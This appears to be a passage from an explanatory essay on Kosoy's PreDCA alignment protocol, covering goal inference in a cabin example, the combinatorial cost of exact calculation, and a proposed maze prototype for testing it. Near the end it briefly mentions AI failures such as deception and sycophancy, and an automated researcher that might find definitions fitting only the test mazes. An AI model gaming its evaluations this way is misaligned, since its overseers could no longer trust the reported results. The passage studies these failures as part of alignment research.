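The cabin example is large enough to show a problem with inferring goals. Suppose a goal assigns 0 or 1 to each of the six histories, so there are 64 possible goals. Suppose also that the person thinks cold and warm weather are equally likely and that the AI is equally likely to turn the heater on or leave it off.

The person's policy is then the single best policy for nine of the 64 goals, and each of these scores the full 2 bits before the penalty for its length. On a cold day, three of the nine goals favour having the heater on, three favour having it off, and three are satisfied as long as the AI starts. The evidence is therefore evenly split on whether the heater should be on, which is the only question the AI has to answer. The length penalty could break the tie only if the chosen language happened to have a shorter word for "on" than for "off".

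If the person was instead certain that the AI would turn on the heater, only four goals fit best. Two of them favour "on" and two are indifferent, so the AI turns it on. If the person was certain that the heater would stay off, the AI leaves it off by the same reasoning. The AI therefore needs to know what the person expected it to do. It can't infer this from the same two choices, because "wants heat and expects heat" and "wants no heat and expects none" explain them equally well.

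This problem could arise outside the cabin, since people usually switch on a machine because of what they expect it to do. A user's other choices would often show what they want. Someone who lights a fire on cold days probably wants heat. But an inference program needs data on enough such choices, and it should give less weight to the decision to start the AI unless it also has data on what the user expected.

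### Why exact calculations stop so early

If chance plays a part, such as a button that works nine times out of ten, the tester can't simply list the compatible universes. The full definition then requires a weight for every physical state paired with every combination of a computational universe and a set that contains it. With n two-output programs, the number of combinations is

2ⁿ × 2^(2ⁿ − 1).

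| Programs | Computational universes | Combinations of universe and set | Substitutions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1,024 | 17 million |
| 4 | 16 | 524,288 | 18 billion billion |
| 5 | 32 | 69 billion | about 10⁴⁸ |

With five programs, storing one eight-byte number for each combination takes about 550 gigabytes, and the tester needs that much again for every physical state. An agent with two actions and two observations already has five programs if it acts twice, one for its first choice and one for each of the four situations in which it could make its second. If it acts three times, it has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 programs, and the number of combinations has more than 600,000 digits.

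The number of substitutions is the easier problem. For each inequality in the theory's first appendix, the tester can find the worst replacement for each universe separately. With three programs, this takes 8 × 8 = 64 comparisons instead of 17 million, and with four it takes 256. If Θ consists of the mixtures of finitely many contributions and everything below those mixtures, a finite list of inequalities is enough. Handling each universe separately doesn't reduce the number of weights, however.

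Dropping dependent programs makes the prototype smaller. Suppose one program always gives the opposite output to another. Θ then rules out every universe in which their outputs are equal, and α can't include such a universe either, because a substitution could move weight to it. The tester can drop one of the two programs, which halves the number of universes. If Θ allows N universes, there are N × 2^(N − 1) combinations, however many programs there are. A user with ten decisions but only four possible policies, plus an AI with two possible policies, again gives N = 8 and 1,024 combinations.

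But the tester can't invent dependencies to save memory. Suppose they allow only two policies for the person in the cabin, always pressing the button and never pressing it. If the person presses it on a cold day, that physical fact also determines what they would have done on a warm day. The transform then counts the person's response to warm weather as a computation the universe runs, even though the weather was never warm. This would be correct if mathematics guaranteed the dependency, but here the tester added it to save memory.

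Making the world deterministic reduces the computation the most. A computer can then list the universes and group them by the histories they produce, without storing any sets. With 21 programs, there are about two million universes, which an ordinary computer can list in seconds.

### A maze with 21 programs

Twenty-one programs are enough for a user with 20 yes-or-no decisions and an AI with one, which allows a prototype in which no step is trivial. Suppose a maze has 20 places, each with two exits. The user has a favourite place and always takes the shortest route to it. Another place contains a switch that starts the AI the first time the user steps on it. The AI then moves the user to one of two places, and the user walks on from there. The user doesn't know what the switch does, which avoids the problem in the cabin.

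The program would receive the map and the user's 20 decisions, but not their favourite place. It would then:

1. work out which programs the universe runs for every starting place and every possible set of outputs, which takes about 42 million short simulations;
2. score the user's policy on each of the 20 possible goals by comparing it with all of the roughly one million policies;
3. check whether the user could have avoided the switch;
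4. move the user to whichever of the two places is closer to the goal with the highest score.

The user's choice at the favourite place doesn't matter, which leaves 19 choices worth at most one bit each. Naming one of 20 places takes about 4.3 bits, so the correct goal scores at most 19 − 4.3, or about 15 bits, and less if both exits are equally quick from some places. The chance that a random policy scores at least t bits on any of the 20 goals is at most 2⁻ᵗ. A threshold of 10 bits would admit fewer than one random policy in a thousand, so this maze can test the agency measure in a way the cabin can't.

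A second map with its own probability would give the program another hypothesis to weigh. The programmer would then have to decide how to combine the goals inferred under different maps. In the first account of PreDCA, Kosoy suggested either putting the utility functions on a common scale "somehow" or holding a vote among the hypotheses, weighted by probability.

The tester could then remove the labels that mark which programs belong to the user. Any of about two million groups of programs could be an agent, and there are about ten billion combinations of a group and a policy to check, which is a large calculation but not an impossible one. If the AI moves the user closer to their favourite place, the user and the AI together score about 1 bit higher as an agent than the user alone, so a detector that picks the highest score would merge them. Looking only at the time before the AI starts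 might prevent this, and the prototype would test whether it does.

Physicalist Superimitation also needs a causal loop, which the maze lacks. In the smallest world with such a loop, an AI prints 0 or 1, a user sees this and answers yes or no, and the AI then makes a second choice. If the second choice can depend on everything before it, the AI has five programs and the user has two. There are eight histories, and each involves three of the seven programs, so a tester can calculate the conservative transform by hand. The user has only two decisions, so the tester would again have to label the agents.

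### What to make of the result

If the AI moves the user to the wrong place, the tester can replace each step's result in turn with the right answer until the AI behaves correctly. The tester can then check the code, definition and settings, such as the baseline, of the step whose replacement fixed the behavior.

The utility formula would be one of the first things to suspect. Kosoy told the trainees that it was her best guess after thinking for a short time, and that she was far from confident in it. She was fairly optimistic, though, that the 2021 definition of agency was close to correct. So far there is little evidence for either, since nobody has computed either of her agency measures or implemented her method of picking out the user, and readers have refuted her original conjecture about when a policy determines a utility function.

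As in the experiment with a limited planner, the candidate goals should include the contrived goal of making exactly the user's choices, written in its shortest form. An AI that adopted this goal might still choose correctly in the original maze but fail if a passage closed, because it would be trying to repeat the old route instead of reaching the destination. The tester should therefore close some passages after the program has chosen a goal.

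Success would reveal little about larger worlds, where a practical algorithm has to skip most of the possibilities. Unlike a person, the user in the maze also has only one goal, which is on the tester's list, and never makes a mistake. The AI's advantage is an extra action, whereas Kosoy wants the protocol to work through extra computing power. Testing that would require adding calculations that only the AI can finish, and each calculation adds another program.

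### The people and time available

A prototype of this kind would perhaps take a few weeks for a programmer who understands the definitions, though few people do. According to Kosoy's funding proposal, her research group consisted of herself and Appel and had spent about $400,000 in the past year. She asked for money to hire a third researcher for about a year, and the funding platform lists the request as unfunded. The group mainly studied how learners can exploit a world made of reusable parts, how agents can reason about their own calculations, and how several agents interact. All three areas could eventually support the protocol, but none involves building it.

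*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* ends with "See you all in 2028!" and a footnote that reads "I hope...", which is a sign-off, not a date for finishing the protocol. In the same article, Kosoy wrote that progress per hour of work had been good, but that most of the work still lay ahead and it was much harder to say whether a solution would arrive in time.

She has since said that she hopes to build a superintelligent AI based on the protocol, but only under certain conditions. The theory would have to be far more developed, and researchers would have to validate its assumptions extensively, both in theory and by studying scaled-down models. She would also want to wait until she could delay no longer because other projects were about to create an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She supports a global moratorium that would apply to her own group. Her plan therefore includes small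 working models, but the progress of other developers could leave little time to learn from them.

AI systems might speed this up. They have already written up most of one of Kosoy's papers from her notes. One commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggested that large numbers of automated alignment researchers could solve Kosoy's open problems. Another had more hope for agendas that rely on automating research than for theoretical work based on AIXI.

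When Anthropic tested whether AI agents could do alignment research on their own, it had them work on failures such as deception and sycophancy, partly because public benchmarks can measure success on many of these. Kosoy's questions are mostly harder to score, because a computer can check a formal proof but not whether a definition of "user" picks out the person we mean. In the maze, though, the tester chose the favourite place and knows where the AI should move the user, so an automated researcher could try many versions of the definitions and score each one. The scoring would need to use mazes the researcher had never seen, since it might otherwise find definitions that fit only the mazes it was given.
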